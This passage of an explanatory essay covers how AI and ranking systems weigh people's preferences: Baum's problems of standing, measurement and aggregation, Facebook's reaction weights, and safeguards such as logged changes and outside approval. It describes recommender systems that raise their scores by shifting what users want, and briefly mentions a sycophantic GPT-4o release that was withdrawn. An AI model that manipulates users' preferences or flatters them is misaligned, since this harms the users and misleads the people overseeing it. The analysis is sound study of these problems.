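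The imbalance can grow if junior reviewers get poor suggestions, use the assistant less and so supply less data for the next version. In Stanford's illustration, a 10 per cent advantage becomes 40 per cent after 15 rounds. This assumes that the assistant's quality rises more than proportionally with the data it gets from a group. Returns to data usually diminish, in which case the same loop would narrow the gap unless badly served people stop using the assistant altogether.

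### Standing, measurement and aggregation

A company that wants to avoid imposing its own values might let the public decide. Baum argues that it must first make three ethical choices:

1. Standing: whose views count.
2. Measurement: how to find out what those views are.
3. Aggregation: how to combine them.

He illustrates standing with self-driving cars, whose energy use per mile can vary by 13 per cent depending on how they are programmed to drive. A car that learns from its passengers gives standing to people who want to arrive sooner but not to people who live with the pollution. Children are another hard case because elections exclude them, although about a quarter of the world's population is under 15.

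To illustrate the problem of measurement, Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would do the opposite of one that followed her views on how people should drive. The compromise of equal totals doesn't help, because the company can't weight her signals by accuracy until it has decided which of them it wants to predict. The choice can make a very large difference. Across 41 studies of how people value the future, estimated annual discount rates ranged from −6 per cent, which makes later gains worth more than immediate ones, to infinity, which makes later gains worth nothing.

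Aggregation is difficult even when the company has measured how strongly people feel. One person may believe that nobody should ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict driving. If neither will accept any trade-off, both preferences are in effect infinitely strong. The company can cap the strength of each preference, but that misrepresents what both people believe.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise argue that collecting people's preferences moves moral choices elsewhere, often out of sight. (This is Kevin Baum; the 2020 paper is by Seth Baum.) They discuss a platform deciding whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. The platform could ask its users, but it would still have to decide whether the girl, now a woman, should have one vote among millions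 or a veto.

The company can't avoid choosing a rule by letting the process choose its own, because the process needs a rule for making that choice. In the nine-person example, Copeland's rule picks A and Borda's rule picks B. Suppose the nine vote on which rule to use, and each supports the rule that gives the answer she prefers. If a bare majority can change the rule, the five who prefer A get Copeland's rule whatever the company started with. If a change takes two thirds, neither side has the six votes it needs, and the company's original rule stays. Choosing between a bare majority and two thirds requires another rule, and so on. Seth Baum gives the historical example of women in the United States and other countries, who first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

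Baum concludes that the regress weakens the case for following society's views at all. This goes too far if the alternative is that designers choose the answers themselves. A company that decides who votes and how they vote still leaves the result open, and Baum accepts that this can reduce how much designers impose their own views. Somebody has to make the first decision, but they needn't control every later decision.

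### Facebook's reaction weights

At Facebook, the same managers chose the weights and the measure of success, and decided what to change. In late 2017, the company was worried that people were commenting and posting less, so it reorganised its news feed around a score for "meaningful social interactions" that gave points for each kind of interaction.

Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that became public in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports the launch and its effects. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* covers the dropped plan and the later cut to reactions. Nieman Lab (2021) describes what happened after Facebook removed the weight on "angry".

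| When | Change | Reason | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | A reaction such as "love" or "angry" counts as 5 likes, and a substantial comment as 30 | People were interacting less, and a reaction takes more effort than a like | Comments fell more slowly and daily use mostly improved, but many users surveyed said their feeds had got worse |
| 2019 | None, because Facebook dropped a plan to cut reaction weights | Reluctance to judge between emotions | – |
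| Spring 2020 | For civic and health posts, less weight on predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares | Concern that reshared posts spread false and harmful content | Less false content in early tests |
| 2020 | Reactions count as 1.5 likes | A decision that reactions as a whole counted for too much | Not reported |
| Autumn 2020 | "Angry" counts for nothing | Posts that drew angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation | Less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, with no change in users' activity |

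(Facebook also seems to have lowered "angry" from five likes to four before 2020, but published accounts disagree about whether it was still treating all reactions alike at that point.)

According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook based the original weights partly on a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also used experiments, in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore mixed what users valued with what kept them posting. The document describing the survey doesn't mention asking people about the posts themselves.

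The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended Facebook's weight of five, arguing that a less common reaction is a stronger sign of interest than a like. It added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence overall. That fairly answers the claim that Facebook mainly rewarded anger, but a total for the whole platform doesn't show which reactions determined how far political posts spread.

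Producers believed that hostile posts did better. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent. In Milli and colleagues' model of two producers, manipulation cancels out and leaves the user's ranking unchanged, but the Polish party changed the content available to be ranked.

In April 2020, Facebook's integrity team asked to extend the limits on reshares beyond civic and health posts. Hagey and Horwitz report that Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the score that the weights defined. Changes to the weights were thus being judged by the score those weights produced, so a change that corrected the score by removing worthless interactions would have looked like a loss.

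The results for "angry" are encouraging because Facebook found no such loss, but they come from the company's own data scientists. The same overhaul also changed other reaction weights and filtered out some comments, so the cut to "angry" may not explain all of the improvement.

### Systems that shape the wishes they satisfy

Even well-chosen weights can mislead a company if its system changes what people want. Suppose a viewer wants short clips to make up 30 per cent of her feed, and each week the share she wants moves a tenth of the way towards the share she was shown. If the service always shows her 10 percentage points more clips than she wants, the share she wants rises by one point a week. After 40 weeks, she wants 70 per cent clips. The feed was never more than 10 points from what she wanted at the time, so a weekly satisfaction score would show nothing unusual.

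A service that trains its system on long-term satisfaction can unintentionally reward it for changing what viewers want. If the service can satisfy 90 per cent of people who want clips but only 60 per cent of people who want documentaries, it can raise its score by turning documentary viewers into clip viewers, without improving its programmes. Online revision can add to the problem, because a method that weights signals by predictive accuracy will give a viewer's clicks more weight as they become easier to predict, even though the service helped to make them predictable.

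*Constructive Alignment* cites two large studies of Facebook as evidence of such influence. In one, changing the feeds of 689,003 people shifted the emotions they expressed. In the other, people who left Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Emotions and polarisation can affect what people want, though they aren't the same as wishes.

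The paper proposes treating a person's preferences as something the system affects, and letting it pursue her well-being only within five limits:

- It should not create lasting conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values.
- She should endorse the result when she looks back on it.
- It should move her preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have gone.
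- It should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

For the limit on influence, let $\Delta_t$ be the distance at time $t$ between her expected preferences with the system and with a baseline, such as no intervention. The system must then satisfy

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max},$$

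where $B$ is a total budget for influence and $\delta_{\max}$ is meant to limit its speed. If the viewer's wish would otherwise have stayed at 30 per cent, the distance is 1 after the first week, 2 after the second, and so on, and a budget of 100 runs out in week 14. But the second condition doesn't limit speed as written. With $\delta_{\max}$ at 10, the system could move her wish by 10 points in a day, but not by 11 points over a year.

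Looking back is a weak safeguard by itself, since a viewer who has come to love clips may well endorse the feed that changed her. The budget depends on the baseline, and a baseline of no intervention protects an addiction or a prejudice as firmly as a considered value. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges this and says intervention may be necessary in such cases. It leaves others to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the budget, and it doesn't test the method.

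*Constructive Alignment* also discusses a stricter rule from earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, which allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person's preferences. The paper objects that this would often mean doing nothing. A defender could reply that the strict rule at least doesn't let a company decide which changes in its users are improvements. Carroll and colleagues also found that recommender systems favour what a person wants now, while RLHF favours her judgment after the interaction. Designers therefore decide which version of a person counts, as well as which people count.

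### Limits, records and outside approval

A company can restrict how its weights change even if nobody agrees on the ideal weights.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on weights | One person or signal taking over | Harm within the limits |
| Logged changes | Changes that nobody can trace or reverse | Problems that only insiders can read about |
| Outside approval | A company judging changes by its own score | Weights that drift without a decision |

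Limits on weights are the easiest to enforce automatically. Under the truthful online mechanism, a rater who honestly disagreed with most customers ended up with a twentieth of the other rater's weight. A floor set at a quarter of the other rater's weight would have left him with 20 per cent of the total instead of 5. The same floor would have protected a rater who clicked at random equally well, so a floor suits decisions about values better than questions of fact.

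A limit also has to apply to the right number. Facebook tried to demote harmful posts by halving their scores, but Nieman Lab reports that a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of a feed. A cap on the final score would have kept them from the top.

A log should record the reason for each change and who is likely to gain or lose by it. In the form Stanford suggests, the entry for weights based on data volume would say that the company chose statistical efficiency over equal influence, which benefits people who supply a lot of data. The log should also record each group's actual share of the weight, because heavy users can start to dominate without anyone requesting a change. Recording these shares may require personal information, which creates a privacy risk. People outside the company also need to be able to read the log. Facebook's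 staff documented many of their concerns about the feed in detail, but the public learned of them only through a whistleblower.

Outside approval addresses the conflict of interest by preventing a company from rejecting a correction merely because its own score would fall. Stanford recommends advisory boards of affected people, and an automatic review if one group gets, for example, twice the quality of service that another does. But board members have interests too, and someone has to appoint them, so the question of who should decide remains.

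A board could approve the rule for updating the weights, the range within which they may move and the measure of success, and require a new decision if any of these changed. It could not approve every update of a system that revises its weights each round. The company should be free to return at once to weights the board had already approved. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, and waiting for permission would have kept it in use longer.
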